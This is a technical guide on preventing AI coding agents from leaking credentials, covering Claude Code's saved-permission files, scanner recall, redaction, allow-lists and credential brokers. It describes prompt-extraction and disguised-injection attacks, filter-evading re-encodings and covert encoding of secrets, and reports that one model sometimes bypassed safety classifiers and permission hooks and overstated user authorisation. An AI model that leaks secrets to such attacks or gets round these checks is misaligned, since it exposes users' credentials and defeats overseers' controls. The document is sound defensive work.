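Apiiro's study of November 2026 found much lower recall in the settings files where Claude Code saves approved commands. When a user answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code adds a rule to such a file in the project folder and runs matching commands without asking from then on. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that some rules are patterns, such as `npm test *`, while others contain one exact command, including any password in it. At Northmill, such a rule could look like this:

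```
"Bash(PGPASSWORD=harbour42 psql -h db.northmill.example -U app)"
```

Claude Code configures Git on the user's computer to ignore the settings file, but this has no effect on a colleague's copy of the project or on a file that someone has already committed. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, and in 539 of them a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro reproduced the problem with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models and attributed it to Claude Code rather than to the models.

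Apiiro searched GitHub from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 public copies of the file, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret. Together they held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 server logins and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro's larger total of 2,539 secrets also covers older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose and saved chat transcripts.

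Apiiro then ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 files. iTnews gives the results, from which the third row follows:

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks flagged the file | 564 | 50% |
| TruffleHog flagged the file | 643 | 57% |
| At least one of them flagged it | 907 | 81% |
| Both missed it | 215 | 19% |

These figures count files, so a scanner that found one secret and missed another in the same file still counted as catching that file. If the two scanners' misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 238 files, and the real number was slightly lower. Each scanner therefore caught many of the files the other missed. A redactor that combined both sets of rules would find considerably more than one that used either set alone, but it would also have the false positives of both.

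The recall figures depend on what Apiiro counted as a secret. A value had to either match a known key format or be a password or token next to the address of a public server, and an AI reviewer had to agree that it was a secret. A password for a database on an internal address would not qualify, and neither would Northmill's payment key, whose format nobody outside the company knows. Scanners probably miss such secrets more often, so their recall on all the secrets in these files may well be lower than the table shows. It could also be higher, because Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, and some may have been dummy values that a scanner was right to ignore.

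GitGuardian counted the credentials in everything pushed to GitHub in these files between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files that have since disappeared. Infobae reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them. The rest were not necessarily false positives, since an owner may already have replaced a key.

### Why ordinary commands hide passwords

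Apiiro, quoted by Cybernews, explains that scanners look for a vendor's prefix or a long random string, and a password in a command often has neither. By contrast, the dummy GitLab token in the example command from GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* is easy to find because it starts with `glpat-`.

Some commands label the password with a name, as in `PGPASSWORD=harbour42`, so an assignment rule such as Caretta's can find it.

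Other commands mark the password only with an option such as `-p`. This option supplies a password in `sshpass -p harbour42` but a port number in `ssh -p 2222`, and in `mkdir -p reports/2026` it creates any missing parent folders. A rule that redacted whatever follows `-p` would remove port numbers and folder names from commands that agents run often. A safe rule also has to name the program, so the developer needs a separate rule for each program that accepts a password this way.

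Apiiro also lists bearer headers in web requests among the secrets that both scanners mostly miss. A redactor with a bearer rule, such as Poolside's, would catch more of them.

### Anthropic's answer

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the discussion forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not removed secrets in the past because "there are many good tools for that", but that the team was looking for ways to prevent the problem. According to iTnews, the team planned to try basic secret scanning and to make auto mode, which lets Claude Code run commands with fewer approvals, catch commands that contain secrets. The team conceded that this might not solve the problem.

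Apiiro's test suggests that basic scanning would help with only part of the problem, since two established scanners each missed between 43% and 50% of the files. Cherny also recommended replacing saved approvals with auto mode, then agreed with a reader who pointed out that the same exposure could happen in auto mode.

Cherny argued that users must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore any settings file it creates. GitGuardian's evidence contradicts this. In all of the about 3,000 leaks it examined, the secret was in a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. The number of new leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian does not know why.

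Apiiro advises developers to refer to secrets by the names of environment variables and to approve patterns instead of exact commands. The saved rule would then contain `$DB_PASSWORD` rather than `harbour42`.

### How many secrets have a recognisable format

Vendor rules can find only secrets that have a fixed format. GitGuardian (2025) reported that generic secrets, such as passwords, database credentials and a company's own access tokens, made up more than half of the leaks it detected on GitHub. GitGuardian sells a product for finding such secrets, so it benefits from this result, but the real share could be higher because its count includes only secrets it detected.

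Truffle Security, the maker of TruffleHog, got a similar figure with a stricter method. It searched a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories and tested each candidate credential against the service that issued it. Its *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that 543,699 credentials still worked in July 2026. GitHub blocks developers from publishing more than 200 types of token unless they override the block, but 51.8% of the working credentials were types it lets through by default.

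Some of the secrets that GitHub lets through are easy to recognise. The largest group is 51,067 connection strings for the MongoDB database, which have a clear format with the user name and password in a URL. GitHub treats connection strings and private keys as generic patterns and doesn't block them by default, because a false positive would stop a developer's work. A redactor can use rules for these patterns more freely, since replacing the password in a connection string rarely harms anything.

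Google's API keys are harder to redact correctly because sensitive and public ones look identical. Truffle Security found 33,343 live keys. A key for Google's Gemini models should stay secret because it can be used to run up charges for its owner, while a key for Google Maps is meant to appear in public web pages. A regular expression can find both but can't tell them apart. If a redactor replaces both, an agent that edits a web page may write a placeholder where the Maps key should be.

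### Nine scanners on running web applications

Agents also read text that never appears in source code, such as server responses and the settings of a running program. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) is the closest test of this situation and examined about 2,000 web applications and related systems at one organisation. In 113 of them, the code or data sent to every visitor's browser contained at least one working credential.

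The organisation had scanned its source code for secrets before release, but the scan missed credentials that were added later, for example when the build server replaced a variable name with its value. A source code scan also misses credentials that an agent reveals by printing a program's environment variables.

Gorijala listed 194 credentials from these applications and ran nine scanners on the same material. Static scanners search the text of the files, while runtime-aware scanners also consider what the application does when it runs.

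| Scanners | Credentials found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Best static scanner | 71 | 36.6% |
| Best runtime-aware scanner | 151 | 77.8% |
| All nine combined | 167 | 86.1% |

Gorijala also reports an F1 score of 0.818 for the winner. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so this score implies a precision of about 86%, or roughly 24 false alarms alongside the 151 correct detections.

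There are reasons to be cautious about the winner's lead. Gorijala acknowledges a conflict of interest as both author of the study and developer of a tool in it. That tool is probably the winner, since the paper also proposes a runtime detection method. A developer who knows the test material can write rules that suit it, even unintentionally. The test may also have been unusually hard for the static scanners, because the organisation's earlier scans could already have removed the secrets that such tools find easily. The credentials came from one organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so the percentages may not be typical.

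Static scanners could not find some secrets, whatever their rules. Some applications encrypted their settings and kept the decryption key in the same file. Static scanners could check only the encrypted text, while runtime-aware detection could find the credential after decryption. Only manual code review found the 27 credentials that all nine scanners missed.

### Adding a language model

An executor can use a language model as a classifier to take account of context that a regular expression ignores. The model may classify `harbour42` as a password in `sshpass -p harbour42` and `reports/2026` as a folder in `mkdir -p reports/2026`, even though both follow `-p`.

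The first is to have the model review only what the rules flagged, as Apiiro did with its AI reviewer. This improves precision but can't improve recall, since strings the rules missed never reach the model. In the invented example at the start, the rules flagged 90 secrets and 1,000 harmless strings. If the reviewer dismissed 95% of the harmless strings and kept 98% of the secrets, 50 harmless strings and 88 secrets would remain. Precision would rise from 8% to 64%, while recall would fall from 90% to 88%.

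The model can instead read the whole text and look for secrets itself. This can improve recall, but models miss secrets too. When compiling the list, Gorijala used Claude Opus 4.7 to search the applications for credentials, and it missed the same 27 as the nine scanners. It proposed 247 candidates, and at most 167 of them made the final list, although some of the others may have been duplicates or identifiers that are public by design.

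A second model, GPT-5.5, checked the 247 candidates and agreed with the first on 207 (83.8%), so even two strong models disagreed on about one in six. Two reviewers who answered yes or no at random would agree half the time, so Gorijala also reports a chance-corrected score of (0.838 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.676, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gorijala does not rank Claude with the scanners because Claude helped write the answer list, and scoring it against that list would be unfair.

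Classifiers also slow the agent down. A classifier as fast as SlotGuard's small local model would add two and a half minutes to a 200-turn session. Running the classifier only on strings that the rules flag avoids most of this delay, since many tool results contain none.

The classifier usually costs little to run. If each of those 200 turns adds 2,000 tokens of new text to the context, the classifier reads 400,000 tokens in total, which would cost 40 cents at a hypothetical price of $1 per million. The agent's own model processes far more tokens because the executor resends the earlier text at every step.

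The more serious problem is that if the classifier runs on another company's servers, the executor has to send that company the unredacted text, including any secrets in it. Using the same provider for the agent and the classifier avoids involving another company, but the provider still receives the secrets the redactor was supposed to remove. A model on the user's own computer can classify the text without sending it anywhere, but it is likely to be smaller and less accurate. Any classifier that reads tool results may also encounter prompt injection, such as an instruction to treat a key as harmless. Regular expressions aren't affected by such instructions, so a classifier should be able to add redactions but not cancel those made by reliable vendor rules.

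### From source code to agent output

Recall on agent output is probably closer to Apiiro's 50% to 57% than to the 88% that Gitleaks achieved in 2023, because agents work with commands, settings and error messages, where passwords are common. Database passwords alone made up 27% of the secrets in Apiiro's files, while passwords of all kinds made up only 1% of those in SecretBench.

Company code also differs from the public code used in most tests. GitGuardian found generic passwords in 24.1% of the private repositories it scanned and 8.94% of the public ones. It found AWS keys in 8.17% of the private repositories and 1.45% of the public ones. An agent at a company works mostly in private repositories, so it is more likely to come across passwords that format rules miss.

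A redactor has some advantages over a scanner. It searches whatever a tool prints, so it can't miss a secret by skipping a file type, which caused some of the misses in the 2023 comparison. It can also search for the exact passwords that the executor supplied.

Northmill can measure its redactor's miss rate by planting dummy credentials in typical tool output and counting how many get through. If it plants 100 and the redactor catches them all, the true miss rate for credentials of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The test also doesn't measure the miss rate for kinds of credentials that weren't planted.

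### The cost of a miss

If a scanner misses a key in a repository, a later scan with better rules may find it, and the developer can then replace the key. When a redactor misses a key in a tool result, the executor sends the key to the model provider at the next step, and nobody gets an alert to replace it.

A rule that missed the secret `harbour42` in a tool result will also miss it in the same words in the agent's reply, so running the same rules again doesn't help. A second filter helps only if it works differently, for example by searching for the exact values of known secrets.

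Small miss rates also add up over a session, and an attacker may need only one missed secret. If a redactor has 90% recall and an agent encounters ten different secrets, the redactor has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of removing all ten, assuming that the misses are independent.

False positives also do more harm in a redactor than in a tool that only raises alerts. A developer can look at a false alert and dismiss it, but a redactor changes the text before the agent reads it, often without anyone noticing. Basak and colleagues cite a warning that too many false positives can lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool. Nous Research did something similar when it turned off Hermes Agent's redaction by default.

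## Why a check in the executor is preferred to an instruction in the prompt

A sentence in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), such as "Never reveal passwords, keys or internal addresses", works only as long as the model follows it. A developer may still prefer it because a language model will often recognise the password `harbour42` from context in an unfamiliar command, where pattern matching can miss it. The sentence also takes a minute to write, covers every format and doesn't corrupt any files.

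### An instruction is more text for the model to weigh

A model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and the results of tool calls as one stream of text, with labels that mark the source of each part. AI companies train their models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above a web page, but this training only makes models more likely to follow that ranking. If a web page contains an instruction to send the Northmill key somewhere and the system prompt forbids it, the model may follow either instruction. Its response can depend on the page's wording and can vary between runs, because models generate text partly at random.

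A message presented as an auditor's request may lead a model to reveal sensitive text, but redaction code only compares strings and doesn't interpret the message. The code also runs on every output, including those in which the model fails to identify the text as sensitive.

The underlying principle is complete mediation, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that a system should check every access to every protected object. A redactor falls short of this if it searches replies but not tool calls, or if the agent can switch it off. An instruction has a more basic weakness because it relies on the model to check its own output, so a text that misleads the model also defeats the check.

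Code also misses secrets. In Apiiro's test, two established scanners each missed roughly half of the files that contained them. But these failures are repeatable. If Northmill plants a dummy key in a tool's output and the redactor misses it, the redactor will miss it every time in that output, and a new pattern can fix the problem permanently. A developer who rewords an instruction has to test it over many runs, and still learns little about how the model will respond to a request that nobody has tried.

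### OWASP's advice on system prompts

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of common security risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It recommends keeping credentials out of the prompt and enforcing permissions in software outside the model, where checks are predictable and auditable. For leaks in the model's output, it prefers inspecting the output with an independent system to relying on an instruction in the prompt. It adds that training a model not to reveal its prompt doesn't guarantee that it won't.

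OWASP argues that developers make a mistake when they store a database password in a prompt, where an attacker can extract it, or rely on the model to enforce the prompt's rules about which users may see which records. In its view, the leaked wording itself is rarely the real problem.

The 2026 edition of the OWASP list renamed this entry "hidden context exposure" and widened it to cover any text that the model can read but the user shouldn't see, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that developers should assume outsiders can discover such text and shouldn't use it as the only control on who may do what. An instruction in the prompt could therefore still serve as an extra layer of protection.

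### The Nevan audit

The largest test of such instructions is Nevan, an audit from late 2026. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it, even indirectly through means such as poetry, translation, riddles or games. The prompt also told the model not to confirm or deny guesses, and to refuse requests for the code "in any form".

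An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the code out of each model by sending it ordinary user messages. A model failed if it printed the exact code even once. Of the 363 models, 296 (82%) failed. Another 17 couldn't take part, for example because they handled only audio, so the failure rate among the models that could answer was 86%.

Most attempts were a single message. The first technique, a request for translation, obtained the code from 116 models even though the prompt specifically ruled out translation.

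The researcher's steering added little. Techniques prepared in advance got the code from 234 models, and two others from the research literature worked against one model each. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and got the code from another 59. After that, the researcher steered it through roughly 2,700 more conversations, mostly with the remaining models, and it got the code from only one more.

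Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that a success shows that a model put a user's request above its instructions at least once, but not how often it would do so. They used one attacking agent and did not repeat the attempts systematically, so they report no confidence intervals. The code was a meaningless string, and a model might be less likely to reveal something labelled as an API key. The models also had no tools and read no web pages. The audit does not prove that the other 50 models are safe, because it counted only exact copies of the code. One of the 50, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, behaved in a way that might let an attacker work out the code without the model printing it.

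The researchers also had to hide the code from their own attacking agent, and they used both kinds of protection. Their software replaced the code with a label in every response before the agent received it. They also kept the code and the conversation records in a folder with a note telling agents not to open it. The agent obeyed the note, but a researcher had to review the transcripts of every session to confirm this.

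### Where the strongest models stand

The 50 models that kept the code secret include most of the newest ones from the leading companies. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7 and all the GPT-6 models in the test did so, while the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 revealed their codes. The 82% figure therefore describes the whole market, with its many small and old models, better than it describes the best models available. It still matters to a company that runs a cheap model.

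Models are also getting better at resisting instructions hidden in web pages and documents. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's system card (the company's published test results for the two models), reports better robustness against this kind of attack. But it also reports that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, and an outsider who wants a key is likely to make such a claim.

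Mythos 5.1 also sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks to finish a task, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started subagents with permission checks disabled. A stronger model may follow instructions more reliably and still be better at getting past a check that blocks it, which makes it more important to prevent the agent from accessing the redactor's settings.

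### One leak in many wordings

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, compared instructions with other defences, which Nevan did not do. They tested a simple agent that summarises a web page and has a dummy session token in its context. Its instructions allow it to send the token only to one trusted host and forbid it to show the token to the user. The attacker controls only the text of the page. The agent takes a single step, either a web request or a reply, and the test software records any request without sending it. An attack succeeds if the agent leaks the token after reading the hostile page but not after reading a clean version.

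Rahman and Kim tried ten kinds of openly worded attack on OpenAI's gpt-4o, 20 times each, and none worked. When they disguised the same leak as a routine technical step, or gave the attacker's server a name resembling that of the trusted host, the agent leaked the token in 64 of 160 trials (40%). Two of the disguises worked every time. Leakage also rose in four of the five other models, including Google's Gemma 2, where it went from 22% to 86%.

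To find out how much the confidentiality instruction helped, Rahman and Kim changed it and ran the disguised attacks on gpt-4o again:

| Instruction about the token | Trials with a leak | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 of 160 | 38.1% |
| Standard confidentiality policy | 51 of 160 | 31.9% |
| List of forbidden actions, plus "in any form" | 0 of 120 | 0% |
| List of forbidden actions only | 39 of 80 | 48.8% |

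The standard policy reduced leakage by six percentage points. This may be chance, since two runs with the same policy differed by eight points (51 and 64 leaks out of 160). Rahman and Kim conclude that the model didn't apply the policy because it failed to recognise the disguised step as a disclosure, not because the attacks persuaded it to abandon the policy. In one run, it described the attacker's server as "the trusted collector".

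The wording of the instruction made a large difference. When it listed forbidden actions and included the phrase "in any form", the agent never leaked the token. Without the phrase, the agent leaked it in almost half the trials. This doesn't prove that a list without the phrase is worse than no instruction, because the number of trials differed and the rates vary between runs.

A developer who writes such an instruction should include the catch-all, since it has no downside. But the result of 0 out of 120 covers only a small set of known disguises, which Rahman and Kim did not rewrite to get around the new wording. Nevan's prompt also contained the phrase "in any form", along with a list of forbidden routes, and gpt-4o was among the 296 models that revealed the code. Unlike in Rahman and Kim's test, Nevan's attacker could talk to the model directly and adapt to its refusals, and the catch-all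 did not protect the same model against that persistence.

Attackers can also easily reword a disguise that works. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one successful disguise, with success rates that ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have a 96% chance of at least one working. Inventing a disguise from scratch was much harder, and 13 new ones failed in all 130 trials. But once a working page becomes public, other attackers can easily adapt it.

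Training the model to ignore instructions in outside text did not solve the problem either. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a published method for this training, on a small Llama model. It blocked a simple standard attack in all 20 trials, while the ordinary model obeyed the attack every time. Against the disguised attacks, the agent with SecAlign still leaked the token in 32.5% of trials. SecAlign's developers trained it for text tasks, not for agents with tools, so this test was outside its intended use.

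The exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and a real agent takes many steps, which gives both the attacker and the defences more chances. Rahman and Kim also tried some of the disguised pages on the ChatGPT product, using a dummy secret in their own account, and it resisted in all 48 valid trials. With so few trials, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 7.4%. They could not tell whether the protection came from a newer model, a filter on web pages or a better system prompt. They checked only ChatGPT's replies and did not test whether it would send the secret through a connected tool.

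### Deliberate re-encoding

Rahman and Kim also put a filter in the executor. It blocks any web request that contains the token unless the request goes to the trusted host, and it redacts the token from replies. Leakage fell to 0% for all six models, but this result is true by definition because the filter blocks exactly what they count as a leak. They ran 720 trials to confirm that the code worked. The filter's false-positive rate of zero also means little, since a random token doesn't turn up in harmless text by accident.

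The filter did much worse when the hostile page asked for the token in an altered form. Ordinary tools sometimes change a secret by accident, for instance through URL encoding, but here the attacker chooses the change in order to defeat the filter. Rahman and Kim tested the plain token and five altered forms of it on gpt-4o. They compared the first filter, which looks for the literal token, with an improved one that reverses these five changes before it searches. They then tried three further encodings that the improved filter was not written to reverse:

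| Form of the token | No filter | Literal filter | Decoding filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token and five expected changes | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Three unexpected encodings | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the first row, the agent leaked the token in 68 of 120 trials without a filter. The literal filter stopped only the eight plain copies and let every altered copy through. The decoding filter stopped all 68 leaks, but its design also partly explains this result, since the researchers wrote it to reverse exactly these changes.

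The 33.3% in the second row is the average of one encoding that leaked in every trial and two that never leaked, so it isn't a typical failure rate. Those two didn't leak even without a filter, which means the decoding filter stopped no leaks in this row.

A developer can add the missing encoding, but the attacker can then choose another that the model can produce. gpt-4o wrote five of the six encodings correctly when the researchers asked it to, and newer models can probably handle many more. An attacker could also split a secret across several requests so that no request contained the whole value, although Rahman and Kim didn't test this.

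The executor could treat everything the model writes after reading a secret as if it might contain that secret, without searching the text for it. This would block the secret however it was encoded, but it would be very restrictive. Once Northmill's agent had read the `.env` file, it would be unable to contact any outside server for the rest of the session.

### Destination allow-lists

A destination allow-list is a less drastic way to avoid looking for the secret. The executor keeps a list of hosts that the agent may contact and blocks every other request without examining its content. No secret can then leak to an unlisted host, even if it is encoded or split up. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing access unless a rule permits it, a principle they called "fail-safe defaults". If Northmill forgets to list a host, a task fails and somebody notices, whereas a forgotten redaction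 pattern may let a key leak without anyone noticing.

The executor also compares host names more reliably than a model does. In Rahman and Kim's tests, gpt-4o sent the token to two servers whose names resembled the trusted one's, in 40% of trials for one server and 70% for the other. Code that compares the complete host name would reject both.

The drawback is that the agent can't do legitimate work on hosts that aren't on the list. Northmill's support agent may need only the payments service and the ticket system, so a short list would suit it. A coding agent that reads documentation and downloads packages from many sites would need a much longer list or frequent approvals. Rahman and Kim did not measure how often real agents can work with a closed list.

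Outsiders may be able to read what an agent posts to an allowed host. If Northmill allows GitHub so that its agent can commit code, the agent can still publish a key in a public repository. An allow-list for web requests also doesn't cover the agent's replies. Northmill therefore still needs to redact text sent to allowed destinations. If only one service should receive a secret, Northmill can use a stricter rule that ties the secret to that service's host, as OpenClaw does.

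Rahman and Kim also reached 0% by splitting the agent in two, so that neither part both read the page and held the token. On clean pages, the split agent still wrote a satisfactory summary in nine out of ten trials. This result again follows mostly from the design, since a component can't leak a value it doesn't have.

### Secrets that leak without appearing in the text

A filter with the right decoder could find an encoded secret in the output. But two studies from 2026 found leaks in which the output reveals something about the secret without containing it in any form.

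In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues told eight commercial models to keep a random number secret and then gave them harmless tasks, such as writing a list of random numbers. All eight refused to reveal the secret in 160 direct requests. The researchers then trained a small language model to guess the secret from the harmless answers. It recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of Claude Opus 4.6's four-digit secrets, which a random guess would get right once in 10,000 tries.

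The likely explanation is that a model avoids the number it has to protect. Suppose that an agent must keep the two-digit code 47 secret and a user asks it for 1,000 random two-digit numbers from 00 to 99. Each number should appear about ten times. If the numbers were truly random, the chance that 47 would never appear is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so its absence would give it away. Fairoze and colleagues measure this avoidance as

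suppression = 1 − p / 10⁻ᴺ

where p is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that equal the secret. The result is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes it as often as chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so it wrote the secret a little over a third as often as expected. Real models also favour some numbers for other reasons, which is why the researchers had to train a separate guesser for each model.

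A stronger instruction can make this leak worse. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a short request for secrecy, the guesser got 5% of the digits right, no better than chance. With a long and emphatic policy, the guesser got 64% right. When the context also contained other numbers of the same length, the guesser could recover only the one the instruction protected. The effect depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked under every wording, while GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing about secrets of four digits or more.

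This method doesn't currently threaten long random keys. At best, the guesser got 41% of the digits right in eight-digit secrets. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right less than once in 1,000 tries, and a typical API key is much longer. The attacker also has to know the secret's length. PINs and short numeric codes are at greater risk.

The attack is more dangerous when the attacker chooses how the output encodes the secret. Fairoze and colleagues used prompt injection to make personal assistants encode the digits of a US Social Security number in an ordinary-looking feature of their text. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini never wrote out the plain number, so exact-value matching would have found nothing. Claude also wrote out the plain number in 69 of its 70 trials, and exact-value matching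 would find it there. But replacing only the plain number would leave the encoded copy in place, so the executor should withhold the whole output if it suspects an attack.

A model told to keep a word secret can still reveal it indirectly. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each of seven models a secret word and asked for a short story that didn't reveal it. The word never appeared in any story, but the story often gave it away. One model with the secret word "violin" wrote about an old stringed instrument. In the main test, a second model read two stories and had to pick the one written by a model with a particular secret word. It chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 named the exact word behind 14 of 30 of its own stories within 20 guesses.

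When the models were instructed more strictly to avoid every theme connected with the secret word, most of them avoided it conspicuously. For Claude Opus 4.6, the second model chose the right story only 25% of the time, so a reader who always picked the story it rejected would be right 75% of the time. Leakage disappeared only when the task left the models few choices about what to write. For example, Claude wrote the same stock joke for 11 of the 15 secret words.

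This kind of leak affects secrets with a meaning that a story can hint at, such as the name of an unreleased product or a customer, but not random keys. If Northmill's agent has the host name `brightwater-migration` in its context and writes a newsletter about the company's plans, a filter can remove the host name but not a story that happens to be about moving house. Neither an instruction nor a string filter reliably prevents such leaks, so the safest remedy is to keep the host name out of the context of the agent that writes the newsletter.

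### What the model can judge

A redactor that only compares strings can't judge what a text reveals. Suppose a customer asks why a payment failed and Northmill's agent answers that the payments service shares a machine with the customer database. The redactor would let the reply through because it contains no address or key, but an attacker could learn something useful about the network from it. If the system prompt says that the reader is a customer and that replies shouldn't describe internal systems, the model can leave this out. It can also give the same fact to an engineer who needs it.

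Instructions reduce some leaks. Holtzman and West compared models that were only given a word with models that were also told to keep it secret. The request for secrecy lowered a second model's accuracy in identifying the word by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of the five models compared and by more for GPT-5.4, but made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6. A stricter instruction to avoid all related themes reduced correct guesses of the exact word from 45 to 2 out of 210.

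An instruction is probably most useful before a secret enters the context. In NordLayer's case, an assistant needed one token and read a whole file of production passwords. Northmill could tell its agent to use `$DB_PASSWORD` in commands and not to open `.env`. The agent can follow this instruction without knowing the password, so the instruction contains nothing for an attacker to extract. The instruction also gives the agent a safe way to finish the task, which a ban alone doesn't. If the agent opens the file anyway, the redactor still searches the output.

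Models are also good at recognising attacks when they have no other task. Rahman and Kim gave gpt-4o-mini a web page and asked only whether it contained an instruction to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 disguised pages and all 30 that asked for an unexpected encoding, with no false alarms on clean pages. The same model had leaked the token in 62.5% of trials when asked to summarise the page. The 100% detection rate is a best case, because the detector's prompt named the behaviour to look for. Other researchers have also shown that attackers can adapt their text to get past detectors. Still, the executor could run such a detector on every page before the agent reads it. The code would then guarantee that the check runs, leaving the model to judge what the page means.

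Northmill's executor can use the login to check whether a user is an engineer or a customer, while the model can rely only on what the user says. The executor should therefore control which secrets a session can use. OWASP recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access and giving each agent as few permissions as possible. The model can then select what to mention from the material that the user is allowed to see.

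### Combining the two

Instructions and redaction work well together against accidental leaks because they tend to fail for different reasons. In a hypothetical example, an agent would write a secret into a reply in 40 of 1,000 sessions, and an instruction reduces this to 10. If a redactor then catches 80% of the remaining secrets, two get through. This assumes that the redactor's misses are independent of the instruction's failures, which is roughly right if the agent copies a password from an error message.

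The assumption doesn't hold against an attacker. Someone who can persuade the model to reveal a secret can also ask for it in a form that the redactor doesn't recognise. In Rahman and Kim's re-encoding test, the literal filter stopped 8 of 68 leaks, or about 12%. At that rate, it would stop about one of the ten leaks that got past the instruction. A second layer helps more if the attacker's wording has no effect on it, as with a destination allow-list.

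Instructions can also make redaction less disruptive. The system prompt can explain that a label such as `[REDACTED:api-key]` stands for a hidden value, and tell the agent to refer to the value by its variable name and never save the label to a file. This makes the agent less likely to overwrite a working key with the label, and the executor's check on file-writing calls covers the cases where it still tries to.

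## Keeping credentials out of the context altogether

A redactor has to recognise secrets in text. Developers can avoid this problem for many secrets by never giving them to the agent. If the model never receives a key, it can't repeat the key, encode it to get past a filter or reveal it indirectly.

Many agents still hold their own keys. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, finds that many frameworks guide developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables, where a command can easily print them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company, one of which had 12 API keys in its shell start-up file, including a GitHub token.

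### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a trusted program that adds the credential to a request so that the agent never holds it. Anthropic suggests this design for deployments that need more protection than Claude Code provides by default. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, and the broker runs outside it. At Northmill, looking up a failed payment could work like this:

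1. The agent asks for a payment record from the service called "payments". Its request contains no key.
2. The broker checks whether this session may use that service.
3. The broker finds the service's address and key in its own store.
4. It adds the key and sends the request to the payments host, the only host it permits for that key.
5. The service checks the key and sends the record to the broker.
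6. The broker returns the record, which the executor adds to the context.

The agent has no access to the payment key, so it can't reveal the key by printing every environment variable in the sandbox, or send it to an outsider if hostile text steers it into trying.

### Docker's proxy

Docker uses a broker with its sandboxes for coding agents. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine, and the broker is a proxy on the developer's computer. The agent makes ordinary web requests and doesn't need to name a service, because the proxy recognises the destination. Some programs refuse to start without a key, so the sandbox gives them a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the proxy checks that the network rules allow the destination. It then looks up the real credential and adds it to the request's header after the request has left the virtual machine.

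Docker's *Manage credentials* states that the proxy adds credentials only to encrypted (HTTPS) requests. Northmill's payments service uses plain HTTP, so the company would have to switch it to HTTPS first.

Developers can also register a custom secret with its own placeholder and list of hosts. Docker's proxy now replaces the placeholder only in the headers configured for that secret. In August 2026, it still replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request. Hostile text could therefore have steered an agent into posting the placeholder in a public comment on a permitted site, and the proxy would have replaced it with the real key.

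This method doesn't cover database passwords such as `harbour42`, because database programs usually connect through their own protocols instead of web requests. For SSH, which developers use to log in to servers, Docker keeps the private key outside the sandbox. Programs inside can request signatures made with it, so the agent can log in with the key but can't copy it.

### Reference substitution

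In reference substitution, the agent writes a reference to a secret in a command, and a wrapper program replaces it with the real value just before the command runs. OpenHands and Letta do this with the names of environment variables. AWS does it for secrets in its Secrets Manager, as AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* explains. An agent at Northmill could write:

```
asm-exec -- psql "host=db.int.northmill.example user=app password={{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/db:SecretString:password}}"
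```

Here `prod/db` names the stored secret, and the last `password` selects one field from it. The wrapper, `asm-exec`, fetches the password and starts the database program `psql` with it. The model normally receives only the reference and `psql`'s output.

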